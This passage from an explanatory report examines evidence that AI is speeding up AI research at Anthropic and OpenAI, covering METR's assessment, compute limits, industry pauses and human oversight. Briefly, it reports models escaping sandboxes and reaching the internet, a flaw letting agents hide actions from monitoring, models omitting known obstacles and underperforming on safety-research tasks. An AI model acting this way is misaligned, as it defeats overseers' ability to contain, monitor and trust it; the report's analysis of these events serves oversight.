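The calculation mixes two periods, since the 80% describes October 2026 while the 1.9 covers the whole year since October 2025. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in the early months, so AI's average contribution over the year was probably smaller than 1.7 suggests. If the pace was still rising in October 2026, AI's contribution then could have been larger.

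The 80% is also METR's subjective judgment, not a calculation. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on AI's share, even though they can see everything METR saw and more. Nobody ran the obvious experiment of having part of the company work without AI for several months and comparing the results. Anthropic would probably not agree to that, and METR's trials ran into trouble even though they asked developers to give up much less.

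Employees' accounts of their work make a large contribution from AI plausible. One researcher recalled that testing an idea used to take a day or two of programming, so some experiments never happened. With AI's help, the researcher now tries far more ideas. METR heard that most of the benefit came from this kind of assistance, with people still in charge, though there were early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training.

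Employees reported the twelvefold uplift in informal Slack polls, which they answered with emoji reactions. A few months earlier, the same kind of poll had given about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. METR gives these answers little weight because people put little effort into them and a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company.

By a rough calculation, the poll and the index are far apart. Under Ryan Greenblatt's formula from the previous section, a twelvefold uplift would make research 3.9 times as fast if computing power stayed the same. If the speed of research determined all of Anthropic's progress, a 1.7-fold acceleration would require only about a 2.7-fold uplift, close to the 2.5-fold uplift Thomas Kwa estimated from counts of code.

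If better methods supply only half of the progress, as in the example above, research must be about 2.4 times as fast to produce the same 1.7, which requires an uplift of about 5. So the employees may have overestimated their uplift by a factor of two to more than four, depending on how much of the progress comes from computing power. Some of the difference may also be real, since the poll covered only the newest model.

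METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computing power would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. METR also notes that its estimate of acceleration could soon prove too low if AI takes over more of the research.

### What Anthropic removed from the public version

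METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It couldn't describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they protected. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

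Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for the company's scaling policy, replied on the day of publication in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he thought it would be wrong to publish what drives the speed-up, because the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

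This is a fair reason to withhold a training method, but a weaker one for withholding everything that would help outsiders judge the 80% estimate, since other companies already know that AI can speed up research. Still, if the best evidence for AI's contribution is that an AI system found a particular improvement, describing that evidence could reveal the improvement.

Others could check the work even if the full report isn't published. Mowshowitz thinks members of Congress should ask for it, and he supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that they subpoena Anthropic.

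Mowshowitz also thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, since METR found the hidden evidence more informative. But METR adds that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Seeing the redacted pages might therefore not settle the matter for outsiders.

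METR's independence is another concern. Donations fund it, and it takes no payment for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic turned down a few of METR's requests for data, and METR described the information it received as relatively narrow. A company that dislikes an assessment can also decline to take part in the next one.

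It isn't obvious which way this would bias the result. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news of faster progress. But the company's safety policy calls for stronger precautions once the pace doubles, and its chief executive had been urging the industry to slow down. METR's finding that the pace had roughly doubled also went further than what Anthropic had told the public in August. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration. So there is little reason to think METR simply wrote what Anthropic or its own staff wanted to believe.

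Even if Anthropic published everything, the most important limitation would remain, which is that the index measures tasks with clear answers. METR warns that it may exaggerate the improvement in real work. Such tasks are also the easiest to use for training, so if Anthropic got better at this kind of training, its models' scores could rise faster without an equal change in how well they choose experiments or work on messy problems. Earlier tests found a gap between performance on scored tasks and on open research questions, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

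### Anthropic's risk reports

METR had already criticized how Anthropic presents such evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed, partly because its own evaluations indicated that the model couldn't do the research by itself. But it found the report's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone.

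The report relied on an internal survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, and in a small survey one answer can noticeably change the result. METR recommended surveying more people, offering more finely graded answers and reporting other data that would show an acceleration early. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the report's argument also depended substantially on evidence that wasn't public, including Anthropic's internal tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

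Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August included an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. The threshold was now a doubling of the company's pace, rather than a model's ability to do research alone. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had considerably sped up its work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating. A saturated test no longer registers improvement, so it can't show that a model has crossed a threshold.

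METR also saw the private version of the August report, in which Anthropic sounded much less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was an acceleration of just below two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

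The public statement was literally consistent with the private estimate, but someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably imagine 1.3 or 1.5 and wouldn't know that the company thought the figure could plausibly be above 2 already. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

No available measurement is precise enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's own interval, based on more recent data, runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A company with a threshold of 2 therefore has considerable freedom to decide when it has crossed it, unless its policy specifies what to do when the evidence is unclear.

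METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it published alongside the main assessment, covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, the public learned of it almost four months later.

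### Why public data show less

The best public models have recently improved about 1.1 times as fast as before, not nearly twice as fast. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since 2024 at 14 to 15 points a year. Chance and the timing of releases could easily explain the difference.

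Epoch AI and METR measure different things, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Epoch AI tracks the top score among public models, whichever company made them. If Anthropic had a slow period and then caught up, its own scores would start rising faster while the top score kept rising at the same pace. METR's figure of 1.4 with all developers included also suggests that the acceleration is smaller outside Anthropic, though the figure may partly reflect differences in how companies tune their models to benchmarks.

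METR's data also include models that the public can't use. If these models are as good as Anthropic's scores indicate, public scores should start to rise faster once Anthropic releases them or equally capable ones. If a public index stayed on its old trend for another year, that would be hard to reconcile with a lasting doubling at a leading company, unless the company was holding back its best models.

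The tests themselves could explain some of the gap. Forecasting AI Futures suggests that Anthropic may optimize its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would raise their scores on those benchmarks relative to Epoch AI's independent tests. METR suggests nearly the opposite, that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Both could be true if the first claim applies to Anthropic's own tests and the second to public ones.

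Epoch AI's index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, even though AI systems were doing little of the research at the time. At Anthropic, for example, code per engineer was still flat that year. An index can therefore nearly double its pace without much help from AI, so the 1.9 figure alone is weak evidence about the cause. The case that AI is responsible depends on METR's other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted.

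The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical that there is any acceleration. In his September 2026 essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If AI were rapidly taking over research, one would expect those results to improve first, because the tasks are closer to the actual work than any public benchmark.

OpenAI's later figures look better. As described earlier, its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, though these may not be the tasks Naam had in mind. Two measurements also can't show whether progress has accelerated, because the success rate would rise between them even at a steady pace. Detecting an acceleration would require at least a third measurement, from well before March.

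For now, the internal evidence deserves more weight than the public scores for judging Anthropic's pace, because METR saw models and records that other outsiders cannot see. But the public data are a good reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its speed. The Indian Express points out that the assessment covers only Anthropic, and a company that writes less of its code with AI, or has less computing power to run agents, might be benefiting much less from them.

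### Where the companies say they stand

Anthropic's threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. METR's figure of 1.9 is just short of that, and a comparison with Anthropic's fastest earlier period could give a lower number. But the threshold also counts progress the company expects, so Anthropic can meet it before the measured pace reaches twice the earlier rate.

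Ajeya Cotra works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work. She read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's announcement to investors that month was based on models it expected to build, so it doesn't show that any existing model had doubled the pace. McCandlish had promised a report on the company's own analysis, including its status under its policy, within weeks of METR's assessment.

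According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic planned to have made its AI much harder to steal by the time it reached this point, and to monitor everything in its own AI development. The exact date matters because if the company recognizes the threshold several months late, it may spend those months doing faster research without the precautions it considers necessary at that speed.

OpenAI's threshold depends more on what a model can do. The company rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement. A model could earn this rating without having changed the company's pace, for instance if nobody had used it for research yet. A company's progress could also double because many people use a model that would fail some of OpenAI's tests. The rating therefore doesn't confirm METR's finding at Anthropic, although both suggest that some AI systems are already useful for research.

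Google DeepMind lists the levels it set for AI research as "not reached". Its models may contribute less to research than its rivals' models do, or it may just have set its levels higher. It is hard to tell which without an outside assessment like METR's.

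## What could stop the trend before AI matches the best engineers?

AI's capability could level off while the best engineers and researchers are still clearly better at what matters most. Current methods might be close to their limit, or might never produce good judgment. Chips, electricity or money could run short, or people could decide to stop developing AI. Any of these could slow progress, but there is little sign so far that one of them is about to halt it.

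Slower progress would mostly delay the point at which AI matches the best engineers, and only a near halt in growth would prevent it. A time horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, can serve as a crude stand-in for matching them. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, about seven doublings short of that. Seven doublings would take a little over two years at the recent rate of one every four months, about four years at the older rate of one every seven months, and about eight years at one every 14 months.

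### Exponential growth and S-curves

Bacteria in a dish double at regular intervals until food runs short, and then their numbers level off. The simplest S-curve, the logistic curve, describes this kind of growth. If *y* is the current level, *K* the ceiling and *r* the initial growth rate, the proportional growth rate at any moment is

*r* × (1 − *y*/*K*)

While *y* is a small fraction of *K*, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential, so forecasters can learn almost nothing about *K* from the early data. By the time *y* reaches half of *K*, the growth rate has halved.

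Suppose a model's time horizon starts at one hour and initially doubles every four months. The table compares its growth with no ceiling, a ceiling of 1,000 hours and a ceiling of 100 hours.

| Months | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 28 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 40 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After 16 months, the three curves are within about 15% of each other. A measurement as imprecise as METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, couldn't distinguish them. A year later the lowest curve is well below the other two, but by then all three are far above the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably.

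The curve might be about to bend, even though it hasn't bent yet. But even if every exponential ends, that gives no reason to expect this one to end at any particular level. It could end well above the best engineers, in which case the trend would not have stopped before AI matched them.

A single logistic curve also fits the recent data badly. Its proportional growth rate can only fall, but growth in METR's time horizons has sped up, with the doubling time dropping from about seven months to about four. A better version of the argument uses a series of S-curves, one for each new method. Companies first improved models mainly by making pre-training larger, then added much more training on problems with checkable answers. On this view, growth speeds up when a new method starts to work and slows as its gains shrink, so progress stalls if the latest method is exhausted before anyone finds the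 next one.

The acceleration surprised even people who expected fast progress. According to thezvi, forecasters at the AI Futures Project had expected benchmark trends to slow down if they changed at all, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had given about a 4% chance to what happened. The acceleration is fairly strong evidence that the trend was not already flattening in 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2028, when companies may depend on methods that nobody has tried yet.

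Zvi Mowshowitz thinks some people have now overreacted. He notes that past observations are noisy and that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can shift the forecast dates a lot. Even without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

### Doubts about the present methods

Several well-known researchers think more data and computing power won't be enough. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He has argued for years that predicting text doesn't teach a system how the physical world works, and that real planning requires a model that can predict the consequences of actions.

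He may be right about human-level intelligence but wrong about AI research. Writing a training program and reading its results involve almost nothing but code, numbers and text, so a system that couldn't load a dishwasher might still be able to do both.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the field, disputed the claim in September that GPT-6 Astra was a general intelligence, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). He has long argued that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data but fail unpredictably on others, so they need to be combined with systems that manipulate explicit rules and symbols. Coding agents already do this in part, since they write programs, run them and use the output to correct their mistakes. It is still unclear whether that is enough for problems unlike anything in the training data.

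Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, makes a more practical case in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *AGI is still a decade away*. He thinks agents lack several abilities a good employee has, such as continuing to learn from what people tell them, and that fixing these gaps will take about ten years. He also found coding models of little use on an unusual project, because they kept pulling his code towards more common designs. But the interview predates the 2026 models, and Karpathy expects slow progress that eventually solves these problems.

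Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, calls the idea of AI building itself "nonsense" in Live Science. The article also suggests that self-improvement could use more resources than its gains are worth. This is a reasonable worry, since failed experiments use resources too. But "nonsense" is hard to defend as a claim about what AI can do after ten agents each turned a raw language model into a working assistant in six days. Those agents relied on standard recipes, and nobody has shown that AI could decide which methods should come next.

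Other critics mostly question how far and how fast the trend will go. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says Anthropic's code figures show a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". He expects AI to keep progressing but isn't sure whether that progress will speed up. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes Arun Rao of UCLA, who expects "a longer journey than Anthropic expects". The article concludes that recursive self-improvement is distant and probably needs several breakthroughs.

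These are good reasons to doubt that AI will soon design its successors, but not reasons to expect progress to stall. If AI did nearly all the engineering but a breakthrough in its judgment took another ten years, people would direct a much faster research process in the meantime.

Newer evidence about judgment also weakens the sceptics' case, but only partly. The best models now match or beat experts at choosing experiments when they can see a score, but agents have done badly on open questions where they had to decide what counted as an answer. A stall is most plausible in this second kind of judgment, because no program can grade whether a research question was worth asking.

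Some critics attack the motives behind the claims. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained of a "hype train" on recursive self-improvement. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR's assessment appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The timing is weak evidence about whether the trend will continue, because a company has the same motive to advertise progress whether it is real or imaginary.

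### Chips, power and money

*RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Matthew Barnett, co-founder of Mechanize, says "data and compute bottlenecks" stand in the way of recursive self-improvement. This seems to be the best argument for a slowdown, because it doesn't require guessing what neural networks can learn. Data and compute have been growing at a rate that can't last.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mostly in data centers and the equipment inside them. This was 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At the same growth rate, they would spend about $1.3 trillion in 2027, $2.3 trillion in 2028 and $4 trillion in 2029, which is more than a tenth of the present US economy. Investors might pay for another year or two of this growth, but it has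 to slow eventually unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster.

Power is a more physical limit. In September, Epoch AI put the largest operational AI data center, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A site ten times as large would draw about as much power as New York City on a hot summer day. Companies can spread the work over several sites, but each needs power plants, transmission lines and permits, which usually take longer to get than chips.

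Chip supply was still growing quickly in the summer. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 26 July was $96.2 billion, 106% more than a year earlier, Fortune reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*. Revenue can overstate growth in computing power if prices rise, or understate it if each dollar buys a better chip. AI chips also need stacks of fast memory, almost all of which come from three manufacturers, so a memory shortage can delay finished systems even when there are enough processors.

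The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. An important part of his case concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which a model practises tasks. Companies could multiply this stage many times at little extra cost when it took up very little of the training budget, but the same increases become expensive once it is as large as pre-training.

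If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. If it uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord also argues that reinforcement learning needs very large increases in compute for each further gain. If he is right, some of the rapid progress since 2024 came from scaling up reinforcement learning while it was a small share of training compute, which companies could do only once.

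Companies might still find new sources of progress that need little extra compute, as they did in 2024. METR's assessment of Anthropic offers some support for this, because progress at the company sped up without a matching acceleration in training compute, and METR tentatively saw no bottleneck that would stop it in the next 12 months.

A shortage of compute would therefore probably slow progress rather than end it. In the earlier illustration of Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration, growth in computing power contributed 0.5 and better methods contributed the other 1.4. If computing power stopped growing but methods kept improving at the same rate, progress would still be 1.4 times as fast as it used to be. The actual figure would be lower, because researchers also need chips to find better methods, but it would have to fall a long way to reach zero.

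Money could disappear faster than chips or electricity. If investors decided that the spending would never pay off, companies might cancel data centers within months. So far investors have been generous. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering in November, the largest on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That is about a ninth of what the four largest spenders planned to invest that year. After a crash, companies could still use their existing chips and models to improve their methods. The length of the delay would depend mostly on how soon investors returned.

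### Slowing down on purpose

People could also stop the trend deliberately, and leading companies began to discuss this seriously in 2026. In July, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, and they noted that each company and country faces strong pressure not to slow down alone.

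OpenAI was the first company to pause training. Heath reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

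During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems they found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

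OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because of safety concerns. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, it published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the halt evidently did not keep the company from moving on to its next model.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for an industry-wide slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz,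 2026).

Amodei hoped pacing would give an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. He wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress."

On 29 September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to police themselves. In early December, Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that no new laws or real enforcement had followed. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) had named the likely obstacles in September: competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump.

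Anthropic took two more steps on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation and described what the company would do without it. Anthropic is delaying the pre-training of its next model from November to January, and will extend the delay if its safety work hasn't progressed enough by then. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* explains that, after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will also try waiting 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable.

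If time horizons double every four months, stopping all progress for six weeks would leave the horizon about 21% shorter than it would otherwise have been, and stopping for 11 days would leave it 6% shorter. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing, so the actual effect should be smaller. At that rate, the horizon would double three times, or grow eightfold, in the year that Amodei hopes to gain.

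The waiting period is also modest. If a company finished a frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of research about 12% of the time, and the company could keep using the previous model in the meantime. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would keep the newest model out of research half to three-quarters of the time. A wait that long could noticeably slow the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next, but it is only a proposal.

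Competition explains much of this caution. Amodei says the leading US developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom more than six months to a year ahead of their Chinese rivals. A company that stopped alone for a year would probably lose its lead without stopping the field. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company's September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that the company makes such decisions without knowing what standards its rivals follow.

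Some people also oppose the whole approach. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. From the other side, thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that the companies haven't given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, and that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely. Giansiracusa said in June that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. Individual companies have paused briefly since then, but he may still be right about a coordinated slowdown.

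The main proposals also wouldn't keep AI from matching the best engineers. OpenAI wants to limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, with safeguards required before each new threshold, but a limit above human ability would still let AI match the best engineers. Amodei wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These would keep people in charge, but progress would still be fast. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely, according to Axios, but neither company has adopted their position. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

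A company might still have to stop because it can't control what it has built. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive as saying the immediate limits on progress will be "monitorability and alignment", meaning whether people can follow what a model is doing and whether it does what they intend. Axios reports that many employees at both companies already think their most powerful internal models can't be safely released. If safety work falls further behind, pauses could become longer and more frequent without any new law. A long interruption seems more likely to come from this than from a voluntary agreement among rivals, though a serious accident could quickly change what governments are willing to require.

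### What would count as a stall

Signs that progress has stalled would have to last through several models to be convincing, because companies release models at irregular intervals and some turn out worse than expected.

| Possible sign of a stall | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Time horizons take longer and longer to double | Not seen. Doubling has sped up, but METR can't measure the newest models reliably |
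| The best score on a public capabilities index stays flat for a year | Not seen. Epoch AI's top score rose about 16 points in the latest year |
| New internal models fall well below a company's earlier trend | Not seen at Anthropic, where they rose faster than the old trend |
| AI keeps improving on scored tasks but not on open research | Unclear. The agents' failures on two papers haven't been retested with newer models |
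| Companies cut spending because new models disappoint | Not seen. Planned investment rose 77% in 2026 |
| Leading developers stop training for many months | Not seen. Pauses have lasted days or weeks |

The fourth sign is the most important to check, because AI could match engineers on every scored test and still be unable to replace the people who decide what to test.

Deliberate delays will make some of the other signs harder to interpret. Anthropic has postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted use of another even inside the company. If more companies do this, public scores could flatten while the best internal models keep improving. Outsiders would then need evaluators with access to those models to tell a real stall from delayed releases.

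## Will people keep directing the research?

If AI capability keeps growing, people could keep directing research that AI speeds up for decades, or that period could end as soon as AI systems choose goals as well as people do. In 2026, AI was quickly taking over the everyday work of research, but people still made the biggest decisions, such as whether to train or release a model.

### Who does what in 2026

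Many researchers at the leading companies now spend more time directing AI systems than writing code. Anthropic quotes an employee who hadn't written any code in about five months. Another employee says that people come up with the ideas, and the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times as fast as before.

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic also concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, according to Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

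OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Output grew in every category between January and August, notably in technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the total.

This fits the company's description, but it is weak evidence that people make the decisions, because OpenAI measured the agents' work by how much text they produced. Choosing an experiment takes far fewer words than programming it. If a researcher asked an agent which of five experiments to run and followed its one-paragraph answer, planning would still look like a tiny part of the agent's work.

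### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its research and development Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's six levels of automation.

| Level | Name | Division of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up, but doesn't change how people do the work |
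| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

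Claude led less than 1% of the measured work in February and 26% in August. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, more than 90% of the work in August was at level 3 or 4, so at least 64% was at level 3. Anthropic found no area at level 5, where an AI system would, without a person, identify a problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution.

Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, is right to put "leads" in quotation marks, because at this level a person still makes the request and approves the result. Even if Claude led 100% of the work, Anthropic would still be in human-steered acceleration. Recursive self-improvement would require level 5, including for choosing what to work on.

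Anthropic had its own models make the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. These records miss whatever people don't write down, which probably includes much of the thinking behind a decision. Claude models may also overrate work that Claude did. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, any such bias would have raised both figures, so the increase is more reliable than the 26% itself.

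The share rose from 1% in February to 26% in August. If it followed an S-curve through those two points, it would pass 90% around February 2027. Two measurements are too few to establish that curve, and the last part of the work may be much harder to hand over to AI. But close human direction of most tasks could plausibly end within a year or so, even if people continue to supervise and approve the work.

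Epoch AI warns that a list of tasks based on how people work could miss the progress that matters. AI systems might not need to write memos for one another, for example, and future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. The index could then show people still doing some of their old tasks even though those tasks no longer mattered.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set the deadline for building the intern, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The company next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The definition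 of the intern doesn't specify how often the system must succeed, so OpenAI had considerable freedom to decide when it had reached the goal.

OpenAI's researchers now delegate a great deal of work to AI agents, according to the company's figures. By mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as one workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI computing a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000.

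As eWeek points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours pursuing a bad idea counts as much as one that solves the problem.

The agents also often needed help. Over the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI doesn't distinguish a small hint from a complete change of plan, so it is hard to tell how much the people contributed. Still, agents that need help this often are some way from running a research programme.

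Interventions also limit how much one person can delegate. If a researcher gives agents four such tasks a day and has to step in once on half of them, the researcher is interrupted twice a day. With 40 tasks, there would be 20 interruptions, or about one every 24 minutes of an eight-hour day. To keep the number at two, the share of tasks needing help would have to fall from one in two to one in twenty.

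But the researcher would then know much less about most of the work. One Anthropic employee says that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

### When people become the bottleneck

If every part of a process speeds up except the human part, the human part limits how fast the whole process can go (Amdahl's law). Anthropic has already run into this with code review. If an engineer used to need an hour to review a day's worth of a colleague's code, reviewing eight times as much would take the entire working day. The engineer can delay the work, read less carefully, or leave some of the reading to AI.

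Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they enter the codebase. The reviewer is a useful extra check, but it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents, so it would be a poor replacement for people unless it improves considerably.

Other companies are likely to face the same problem. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported on 802 developers whose output doubled under an AI mandate. Unless review also gets faster, doubling the output doubles the time needed to review it. On GitHub, developers saved about a billion sets of changes in 2025, according to Anthropic, and by mid-2026 they were saving 275 million a week. That is about 14 times the 2025 rate, and the number of experienced people who can review code has certainly not grown as much.

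Anthropic has also largely automated the monitoring of its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. One automated system checks every action before an agent carries it out. According to Mint, the system analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000.

A second system looks for problems afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. If each transcript took 15 minutes to read, reading them all would require more than 600 full-time staff. People can review 50, but they depend on automated systems to choose the right ones.

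### Why people might stay in charge

Some decisions depend on what people want, such as whether a company's next model should be cheaper, safer or better at biology. No experiment can settle such a question. An AI system could predict the consequences of each choice, but somebody would still have to say which they prefer. This is a good reason to expect people to keep setting the broadest goals, but a weaker reason to expect them to choose individual experiments, where people can often find out later who was right.

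Human control over the largest decisions takes little time. If a training run takes three months, a day of discussion beforehand adds only about 1%, so a company wouldn't gain much speed by leaving people out. The delay would become significant if AI greatly shortened the development cycle, since a day is a seventh of a one-week cycle.

Accountability could keep people involved even after AI makes better decisions than they do. Investors, customers and courts can hold a company's leaders responsible for releasing a dangerous model, so the leaders have a reason to keep the final say. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also raises the possibility that governments will require a minimum level of human involvement in AI research.

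The most urgent reason is that people can't yet trust AI systems to report honestly on their own work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, for example, sometimes leave out obstacles they know about. OpenAI has also found that a model performed worse on tasks framed as safety research. An AI system with a hidden flaw could pass it on to its successor, and a company that had stopped checking might not notice for several generations.

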